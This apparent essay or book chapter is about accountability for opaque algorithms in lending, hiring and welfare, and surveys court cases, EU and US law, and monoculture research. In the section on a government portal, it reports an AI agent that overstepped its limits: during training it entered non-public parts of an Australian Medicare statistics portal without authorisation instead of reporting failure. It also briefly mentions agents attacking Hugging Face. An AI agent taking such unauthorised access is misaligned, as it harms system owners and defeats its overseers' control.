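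The bank, however, can commit itself to the stated reason by adopting it as policy, then check later decisions against that policy and correct the ones that depart from it. Some human institutions work without giving reasons. English and American juries usually give none for their verdicts, and defendants rely instead on rules of evidence, open trials and the right to appeal. A bank that wanted to be excused from giving reasons for its network's decisions would need comparable safeguards.

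### Four cases without a known neural network

Critics of unaccountable algorithms often cite the case of Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors charged over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A judge who had seen his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company behind COMPAS kept its weights secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016, partly because he could check the answers that went into the scores and the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also required future presentence reports containing COMPAS scores to include warnings about the tool's limits. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

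Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the Wisconsin court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The lawyers could answer few of the judges' questions about it. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, so disclosure alone would probably have answered those questions. The court had turned down the company's request to file a brief and didn't use its authority to ask for more information.

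Houston's school district used scores from the software company SAS, which kept its formula secret, to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The scores came from a statistical model, not a neural network. It predicted pupils' test results from their earlier ones and attributed the difference between predicted and actual results to their teachers. The district told teachers that it couldn't correct one person's score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which might change their colleagues' scores too. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim go forward because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. He said SAS could keep its trade secrets, since the proper remedy was to overturn the policy of using secret scores for such decisions. The district later agreed, in a settlement, not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

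Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, to look for people who had received too much in benefits. It took their yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. Suppose someone earned A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Her income for the year was A$19,500, an average of A$750 a fortnight. The program would treat her as having earned A$750 in each fortnight when she received benefits, and unless she could prove otherwise, she might get a demand for money she didn't owe.

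This calculation was simple enough for a schoolchild to follow and see what was wrong with it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that such averaging was inconsistent with the law. Tribunal members later ruled against it in individual cases, but the department neither appealed nor ended the scheme, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$721 million. A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in 2023, and Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations* describes a government review of automated decision-making that followed from the commission's recommendations. The review covers systems with or without AI, which is sensible given that the flaw was in such a simple calculation.

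In the fourth case, the program had the wrong target. American health systems used it to choose patients for extra care, and it ranked patients by how much their treatment was likely to cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that black patients tended to cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care. At the score that led to automatic selection, black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of black patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

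The article doesn't say whether the program was a neural network, and the researchers didn't need to know whether it was. They had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health and costs, and they knew it was meant to predict cost. Any model that predicted cost accurately would have treated black patients in much the same way, so knowing what each unit of a network computed would have helped less than knowing the target.

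None of these four cases is known to have involved a neural network. They show that secrecy, a bad rule or a badly chosen target can do serious harm without one, and that a court or an outside researcher can sometimes expose the problem without understanding every step of the calculation. But they can't show that neural networks would do no additional harm. They date from a time when fewer organisations used them for these decisions, and they became famous because someone found out what had happened, which may be less likely with a more opaque system.

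### An AI agent in a government portal

The next case did involve a large neural network. It concerned an AI agent, which is an LLM that carries out a task by itself with tools such as a web browser. In June 2026, while training and testing an experimental agent, OpenAI asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the agent had difficulty finding the figures and then, without authorisation, entered non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

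The portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems for individual claims. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read any patient's records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Much of the anger was about how long it took Australia to find out. Most of the dates in the table come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

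| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
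| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Opacity may have contributed to the entry itself. OpenAI could reconstruct what the agent did from its records, which Creel would call run transparency. But the sequence of actions doesn't explain why the agent kept going when it met an obstacle instead of reporting that it couldn't find the figures. If OpenAI had understood the model well enough to predict this, it might have prevented the entry. It could also have prevented it by restricting the agent's internet access, and it added network restrictions and monitoring after the incident.

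The delay is harder to blame on opacity. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, so the records already existed. At least 29 more days passed before it wrote to Australia. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also said that OpenAI now monitored training in real time and had alerted New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. Nothing suggests that its models had become easier to understand in the meantime.

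OpenAI's account also changed. In the September email, quoted by Information Age, the company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed login credentials. By the end of the month, according to Anews, it listed credentials among the things the agent had accessed. A longer review may have found more evidence. Australian investigators faced a problem of access, because they could examine their own systems but depended on OpenAI for records of what the agent had done.

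OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and wrote that it would "take accountability" partly by helping Australia develop ways to identify and disclose such incidents. That may be useful, but accountability in Bovens's sense requires a forum that can question the company and a real possibility of consequences. The parliamentary committee did question Kwon. Consequences were less likely because companies could decide for themselves whether to report such breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

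In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review. One is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. Another is to explore a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that didn't take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models caused. Such an offence would close much of Matthias's gap, because a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that the company had foreseen exactly what the model would do. Opacity could still matter in deciding which steps were reasonable. A company might say that nobody could have predicted the model's behaviour, and the prosecutor could reply that this unpredictability was a reason to keep the model off the open internet.

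The Australian government also had questions to answer, because its systems hadn't detected the entry. Albanese said in September that investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In November, ministers called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" but published only the review's recommendations, not its findings.

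## What the law requires people to be told

Dana needs information about her refusal before she can contest it, and how much the bank must tell her depends on where she lives. Her bank is in the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018.

Article 15 lets her ask for a copy of the data the bank holds about her, whatever kind of program the bank uses. The copy alone would show her if a clerk had typed her debt as €90,000.

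Dana can ask for more if the decision falls under Article 22, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 22 forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on contract or consent must at least let Dana give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to step in. Under Article 15 it must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

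The word "solely" leaves a gap. If a loan officer weighs the model's score against other evidence, the decision isn't solely automated, and the bank may not have to explain the model's logic even if the score largely determined the decision.

### When someone else calculates the score

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed part of that gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. After a lender turned down OQ's application, OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that it merely supplied scores, while lenders made the decisions.

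The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's decision counted, the agency would owe OQ no explanation, and the lender usually couldn't give one because it wouldn't know how the agency calculated the score. The duties under Article 22 therefore apply to the agency as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

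The reasoning could apply well beyond credit. Hamburg's data protection commissioner said on the day of the judgment that AI systems, like credit agencies, often do the preparatory work for a decision, according to DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI*. A hospital or an employer that nearly always follows a program's ranking might be in the same position as OQ's lender.

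EU lawmakers have gone further for consumer loans. Under the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, a borrower can ask for a clear explanation and a human review whenever the assessment *involves* automated processing. Dana's bank couldn't avoid these requirements by having a loan officer approve the model's output.

### What counts as an explanation

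In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court described what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her as a bad risk. When she asked why, the agency sent her a score that made her look very creditworthy and said it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting".

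An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. The agency sent nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the agency had done its duty. CK went to court again. This time an expert listed what the agency should disclose, including the formula, the value it had assigned to each fact about her, and scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the calculation.

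The CJEU instead held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. An agency can't meet this standard by sending a complex formula or describing every step, since neither is concise and intelligible. It also can't refuse because the calculation is too complicated to explain. The person must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. The court added that the Austrian judges could accept a statement of the extent to which different data would have changed the result.

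Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why its actual assessment of CK differed from the score it had sent her. The agency would therefore break the law if it gave an invented but plausible explanation, however clear.

A company also cannot refuse just because its method is a trade secret. It must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU's ruling came more than five years after the first ruling in CK's favour.

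Dana's bank could explain the points score in two sentences. It could probably also comply with the law if it used the small neural network, because the network uses only four facts and the bank can rerun it to see what would have changed the refusal. A strict judge might object that a few reruns give examples and not "principles", and the CJEU didn't discuss neural networks. The bank would find it much harder to defend using an LLM that has read Dana's whole application. It can list everything it gave the model, but it can't reliably say whether the model relied on her missed payments, her first name or her spelling.

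An authority that inspected the network in confidence wouldn't learn much from its parameters either. It would do better to ask the bank for a working copy, so it could change Dana's details itself and compare the results with what the bank told her.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the companies that make and use AI systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud, so the list would cover Dana's loan but not a block on her card. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would also leave out tools that only set prices, according to Mondaq's *IA Act banque et assurance*. A list of rules written entirely by people doesn't count as AI under the Act.

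Three of the Act's articles bear on explanations:

- **Article 13** requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that the organisation using it can interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover matters such as its accuracy and limits.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and override it.
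- **Article 86** gives the affected person a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision.

Dana herself would receive information only under Article 86. According to *Bank oceni klienta dzięki AI. Algorytm sprawdzi Twoje dochody i historię płatności*, a Dziennik.pl article for Polish bank customers, that information wouldn't include the model's code. But telling a customer only that an application failed the bank's "internal criteria" may not be enough if the customer still doesn't know which facts mattered.

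The first two articles don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the provisions that lawmakers did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. On that reading, Dana can already use Article 86. But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so a bank could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. Until a court settles the question,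 Dana would be safer relying on the GDPR, which the Act leaves in place, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

Some systems may escape the Act even after the new dates. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already in use by then falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system launched before December 2027 might stay outside it "indefinitely". Critics quoted in the same article expect companies to rush products to market. If Dana's bank introduced its network in November 2027 and retrained it every month on new loans, lawyers could dispute whether any of those updates changed the design significantly.

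### A refusal in the United States

If Dana lived in Ohio and an American bank refused her a $10,000 loan, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its detailed rules, Regulation B, would entitle her to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal, normally within 30 days of a complete application. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision.

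The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for consumer lending, explained in two circulars how the law applies to complicated models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it rejected the defence that a lender's model was too opaque for the lender to understand. A footnote added that lenders who use programs to explain a model after the fact must be able to check that the explanations are accurate, which the CFPB warned might be impossible with less interpretable models.

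The CFPB publishes a form with a checklist of common reasons for refusing or cutting credit. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said it was unlawful for a lender to tick the nearest reason if it was not the real one. If an algorithm had turned someone down because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, it would probably have to name the type of shop, not just "purchasing history". In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had cut credit limits because of purchases at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

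A lender doesn't have to explain why a factor predicts repayment, how much it counted, or what would have changed the result. The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

Even with a simple model, the lender has some choice over which reasons come first. The commentary allows two ways of picking them from a points score. The lender can look for the facts on which Dana scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The table shows both methods for her score, using invented averages.

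| Fact | Dana's points | Average, just passed | Dana's gap | Average, all applicants | Dana's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +60 | +56 | +4 | +80 | −20 |
| Debt | −27 | −24 | −3 | −30 | +3 |
| Missed payments | −20 | −10 | −10 | −6 | −14 |
| Years in job | +16 | +14 | +2 | +20 | −4 |
| Total | 29 | 36 | −7 | 64 | −35 |

A bank that gives two reasons would name missed payments and debt under the first method, but income and missed payments under the second. Both letters would be lawful, but they would lead Dana to fix different things. The same choice of comparison group affects SHAP, so part of what seems like a defect in modern explanation software long predates it.

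A lender using an opaque model can therefore comply with ECOA more easily than the 2022 circular suggests. Dana's bank only has to name the right factors, and the same letter could be accurate for two models that would respond quite differently if she paid off some of her debt.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the CFPB as saying that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

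This changes less for Dana than it might seem to, because the 2023 circular stated that it imposed no legal requirements. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons and the rule against ticking the nearest box both come from ECOA and Regulation B. State attorneys general and banking regulators can also enforce federal consumer law, and the National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. But a lender that sends vague letters now has less reason to fear the CFPB.

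### What supervisors ask about models

Banking supervisors also ask whether a bank understands its models, but they do so because bad models can lose money. In April 2026 three American agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Under this guidance, independent experts should challenge a model and compare its predictions with later outcomes.

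This leaves banks considerable freedom to use opaque models. The agencies accept that studying a model's theory may be impractical, and suggest using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others instead. They also acknowledge that a bank may never receive the code of a model it buys, but they still expect the bank to learn about the model's design and test its results.

The guidance, which is the main supervisory document on models, doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. If Dana's American bank used an LLM to assess her application, the bank's general risk controls would have to cover it. The guidance is also not binding. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

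The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, issues the same guidance and rescinds a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models. It says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

In the euro area, the ECB comes closer to limiting the choice of model. In its guide on the models that banks use to calculate their capital, revised in July 2025, it expects machine learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. This is similar to Rudin's argument, but the bank has to satisfy only its supervisor, and Dana receives no information from the process.

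### Colorado and Britain

Colorado passed a broader American law in 2024. As enacted, it covers AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, including those about loans, jobs and housing. Someone who received an adverse decision would be told the main reasons, including how much the AI contributed, and could correct wrong data and appeal. A human would review the appeal where technically feasible. In August 2025, legislators postponed the law's start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026 to allow more time for changes, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to what a Colorado lender must do now.

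Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then loosened it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, companies there may generally make significant decisions by automated means alone, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records. If Dana lived in Leeds, her bank would not have to fit its decision into one of the three exceptions in Article 22. It would still have to tell her about the decision, let her respond to it and contest it, and have a person intervene if she asked.

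The new law treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". That should cover practices like those the ECB described at banks in the euro area, where a human only explained the decision afterwards. British applicants can also still ask about the logic involved. But the CJEU decided both credit-scoring cases after Brexit, so British courts may take its rulings into account but aren't bound by them.

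### Reasons and review, with a free choice of model

| Rule | What the applicant can get | Human review | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Her data, and the logic of a solely automated decision | Usually, for such decisions | In force |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | An explanation if the assessment involved automation | Yes | Due to apply from 20 November |
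| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Nothing directly | Oversight by the bank's staff | Credit: from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | Unsettled |
| ECOA and Regulation B | The specific, principal reasons | No | In force |
| Colorado's 2024 law, as enacted | The principal reasons and the AI's part in them | Where technically feasible | Postponed in 2025 |
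| UK GDPR, as amended in 2025 | Information about the decision and its logic | Yes | In force |

Most of these laws require reasons, and several require human review, though the main federal law in the United States doesn't. None forbids neural networks or requires a readable model, and none has adopted Rudin's proposal that companies be required to report how well a readable model would have done.

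There is a good case for letting banks choose what type of model they use. A ban on neural networks would rule out Dana's 121-parameter network but allow 3,000 decision trees that nobody can follow either. It would also need rewriting whenever someone invented a new method. A duty to give reasons applies equally to a points score, an LLM and a loan officer. But someone then has to judge whether the reasons are true, which is harder than checking the type of model.

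Human review has a similar weakness. Dana's reviewer can correct a typing error, or learn that Dana changed jobs because her father was ill and decide to lend to her anyway. But if the data are correct and the model is opaque, the reviewer can't find the step where the model went wrong. She can only make her own decision, and she may be reluctant to overrule a score her employer trusts.

### When the bank doesn't have the evidence

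All these duties assume that the organisation can find out how the decision came about. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, argue that it often can't, because an AI-assisted decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and people, and several companies may control different parts of that chain. EU law is increasingly clear about who has to explain the result, but that organisation often doesn't have the evidence to do so.

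When ordinary business software calls an outside AI service, the logs often record the input and output but omit the model's version, the instructions it received, the documents it looked up and the thresholds applied to its answer. The supplier may also have updated the model since then.

Suppose Dana's bank used such a service to refuse her in May, and she complains in September. The bank runs her application again and the service now recommends approval. The model may have changed, someone at the bank may have moved the threshold, or the service may give different results for the same application. Without better records, the bank can't tell which, so it can't explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in May.

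Versioned records, and contracts that oblige suppliers to share them, would solve much of this problem for any kind of model. Interpretability research wouldn't, because a scientist can't examine a model that nobody has kept. The SCHUFA ruling helps when one agency calculates the score, because it puts the duty on the company that has the information, but it helps less when five companies each have part of that information. Article 13 of the AI Act should eventually get some of it from makers to users, but the article won't apply to credit for more than a year.

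### Do these duties keep opaque models out of lending?

Some people, including Amodei in the case of mortgages, expect a duty to explain to keep opaque models out of use, because a bank that can't give reasons for a model's decisions can't lawfully use it. The European Banking Authority (EBA) offers some support for this view. It thinks banks are cautious about AI probably partly because they have to comply with the law. It also judged that the explanation methods available for general-purpose AI, such as asking a model to point to its source, fell short of what customers were entitled to expect, and it saw no easy fix in existing research.

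That is fairly good evidence about LLMs. The large banks in the ECB's workshops kept them out of credit scoring, though the law may have been only one of their reasons.

The duty does much less to keep out other opaque models. Gradient boosting is the most common single method in British finance, and a bank can't follow 3,000 trees any better than Dana can. Lenders can use such models because software turns the models' output into a short list of factors, and the law has mostly accepted such lists. So whether the duty excludes a model seems to depend on whether anyone can produce a presentable explanation, not on how much the explanation tells the applicant.

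Sceptics conclude that the law produces paperwork. CK's case supports them, because the agency answered her request with a statement that contradicted its own assessment, and an enforcement body accepted that statement. The checklist on the American form is another example. Where lenders rely on attribution methods, even a letter written in good faith can mislead the applicant.

I'd not go as far as the sceptics, because a poor explanation can still give an applicant something to dispute.

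CK could see that the agency's account didn't match her refusal, but only because the law had forced the agency to give one. She used the mismatch to take the case to the EU's highest court, though most people who are refused a €10 phone contract would give up long before that.

The explanations are therefore most useful when someone with more time and power than the applicant checks them. A regulator could sample a bank's refusal letters, change the facts given as reasons for each refusal, and rerun the applications. If the reason given in Dana's letter is her debt, but she would still have been refused with no debt, the regulator would have good grounds to ask what else the model had used. This test works on a points score, boosted trees or a neural network, as long as the bank has kept the version that made the decision.

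## When many institutions rely on the same model

After her bank refuses her, Dana can apply to another one, but that helps only if the other bank might judge her differently. Any bank that runs the same model on the same facts will give her the same answer.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines "algorithmic monoculture" as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field contains the same crop.

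Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly reject the same applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all use the same model, that chance is one in ten. The table shows what happens when 1,000 suitable people apply to all ten employers.

| | Ten independent systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
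| Wrong rejections in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People wrongly rejected at least once | About 651 | 100 |
| People wrongly rejected by all ten | Almost certainly none | 100 |

An auditor who tested one employer at a time would find a 10 per cent error rate in both cases, even though the shared model's errors all fall on the same 100 people.

Real employers fall somewhere in between. Even without computers, managers share prejudices and look for many of the same qualities, but they still differ a good deal. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which 21 per cent of firms accounted for 46 per cent of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant whom one firm treated unfairly might do better at another.

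### Is rejection everywhere a special kind of wrong?

Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary hiring rule can wrong people when every employer uses it, even if it wouldn't when only one does. In their view, a single employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but doesn't wrong the people it turns away, because nobody has a right to have employers pursue their own interests sensibly. If every employer applied the rule, the same people would be shut out of work altogether, and an arbitrary rule can't justify harm on that scale. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) explains that they consider this unfair even if the system is accurate overall.

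Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that employers have a limited number of jobs to fill. With 100 applicants for 90 jobs, ten people will be out of work whether or not the employers share a ranking, because when one employer hires the top applicant, the next hires the runner-up. A shared model may still change which ten people miss out.

This is a good reply for hiring, and it shows a weakness in the ten-employer example, which assumes that employers accept everyone they judge suitable. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to loans because lenders have limited money. But Dana's bank uses a fixed pass mark, so it can refuse her without giving the loan to someone else. Hedden and Raghavan accept that with fixed pass marks, more people get through when the algorithms differ. Their reply still partly applies to loans, since a bank with money left over might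 lower its pass mark.

They also find no general answer to whether a shared model is more likely than a mixture of algorithms to exclude a whole group, such as people of one race. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, a shared one is certain to exclude that group, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could by accident.

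According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel's preferred remedy is for individual firms to add some randomness to their screening. This need not reduce accuracy much. Where many different models fit the data about equally well, as in the large Rashomon sets that Semenova and colleagues studied, ten banks could each pick a different one. An applicant whom one bank wrongly rejected would then have a better chance at another.

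### How a more accurate model can lead to worse hiring

Monoculture can also hurt the employers. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each can rank the applicants itself or use a ranking from a common supplier. They prove that, under two conditions, the supplier's ranking can be more accurate than the firms' own, and each firm can prefer it whatever the other does, yet the firms would make better hires overall if neither used it. One condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, the applicant ranked first on either list is still better, on average, than the one ranked second on that list. The other is that the firm choosing second does better if its rival chose less accurately.

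In an invented example of how this can happen, three people apply for the two jobs. Two are equally suitable, and the third, Carl, is unsuitable.

| | Carl ranked first | Carl ranked second | Carl ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own ranking | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| The supplier's ranking | 10% | 44% | 46% |

If both firms use the supplier's ranking, they hire the top two names, so Carl gets a job 54 per cent of the time. If each firm makes its own ranking, the firm that chooses first hires Carl 20 per cent of the time. In the other 80 per cent of cases, the second firm uses its own ranking, which places Carl above the remaining suitable applicant 40 per cent of the time. That is the 20 per cent when he comes first plus half of the 40 per cent when he comes second. His total chance of getting a job is therefore 20 + 0.8 × 40 = 52 per cent.

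The firms will still choose the supplier. When both make their own rankings, each has a 26 per cent risk of hiring Carl. A firm that switches alone cuts its risk to about 18 per cent and raises its rival's to 28 per cent. The rival then switches too, and both end up at 27 per cent.

The loss here is small, and Hedden and Raghavan expect that it usually would be small. They report that when firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise identifies no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

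A supplier could also combine many assessments into one. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan found that firms made the best hires when they all used the average of their separate estimates, slightly worse hires when each used its own, and the worst when they all used a single estimate. They acknowledge that gathering so many assessments may be impractical. The simulations measured the quality of the people hired, so they can't settle Creel and Hellman's concern about candidates who are rejected everywhere.

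### People whom every system rejects

To measure shared failure, Bommasani and colleagues divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. For example, if two lenders each misjudge 20 per cent of applicants and their errors are independent, 4 per cent of applicants should be misjudged by both. If the actual share is 10 per cent, the ratio is 2.5.

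They tested this on records of 1,000 German loans and on American census survey data. They trained models for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone was a good credit risk and whether the loan was large. The models learned either from the same people's records or from separate batches from the same source. Sharing records generally increased the number of people whom every model got wrong, while the models' individual error rates hardly changed. In the census data, the effect was much stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compared groups could miss it.

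The best evidence from real decisions is about hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by algorithms from one supplier, pymetrics. In 42 cases, more than one company used the same model, so an applicant it rejected at one company would also be rejected at the others. Of those who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4 per cent from all ten.

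If each position independently turned away 72 per cent of applicants, about 4 per cent would be rejected from all ten by chance, but the researchers found that the real rate was higher. Creel, one of the researchers, said they had only speculated about the effect before and had now shown it in real hiring data for the first time, according to HR Dive. Some of the people rejected from all ten jobs may have been unsuitable for them, so these rejections were not necessarily errors.

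### Different language models, similar mistakes

Dana might hope for a different answer from a bank that uses another company's LLM. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt she would get one. It compares pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, since two good models will agree on right answers anyway.

| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
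|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

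Flawed questions may explain some of this agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong, including one on which they all chose the same answer. It attributes some of the agreement to flaws in the test, so the models may occasionally have been right.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 LLMs rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. In a simulation, 20 firms with the same job description each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20 per cent got none. Part of this gap is harmless, because sensible firms should all reject a truly poor candidate.

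Results were better when each firm had one job to fill and applicants could choose between offers. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same LLM, because the applicants it favoured had many offers to choose from. Sending out many applications also mattered less. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times when firms chose at random. That helps people who don't have time to apply to dozens of firms. The firms did best with the latest LLMs, whose greater accuracy outweighed their similar mistakes.

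The newest LLMs in the hiring test date from 2024. If greater accuracy continues to make models more alike, current ones may overlap even more, but the study can't show whether they do.

### A small number of suppliers

Few organisations can afford to build their own systems. *Algorithmic Pluralism* reports that over 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used the same résumé-screening service. Foundation models make such sharing even more likely, because very few companies can train them and many others build on them.

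How a company adapts a foundation model can also affect how many errors it shares with other companies using that model. In Bommasani and colleagues' 2022 experiments with images and text, systems that left the foundation model's parameters unchanged failed more uniformly than systems that retrained them all. For images, to the researchers' surprise, models trained from scratch failed most uniformly. A bank that retrains a rented model on its own loan data may therefore share fewer errors with its rivals than one that uses the model unchanged, though nobody tested this on loan decisions.

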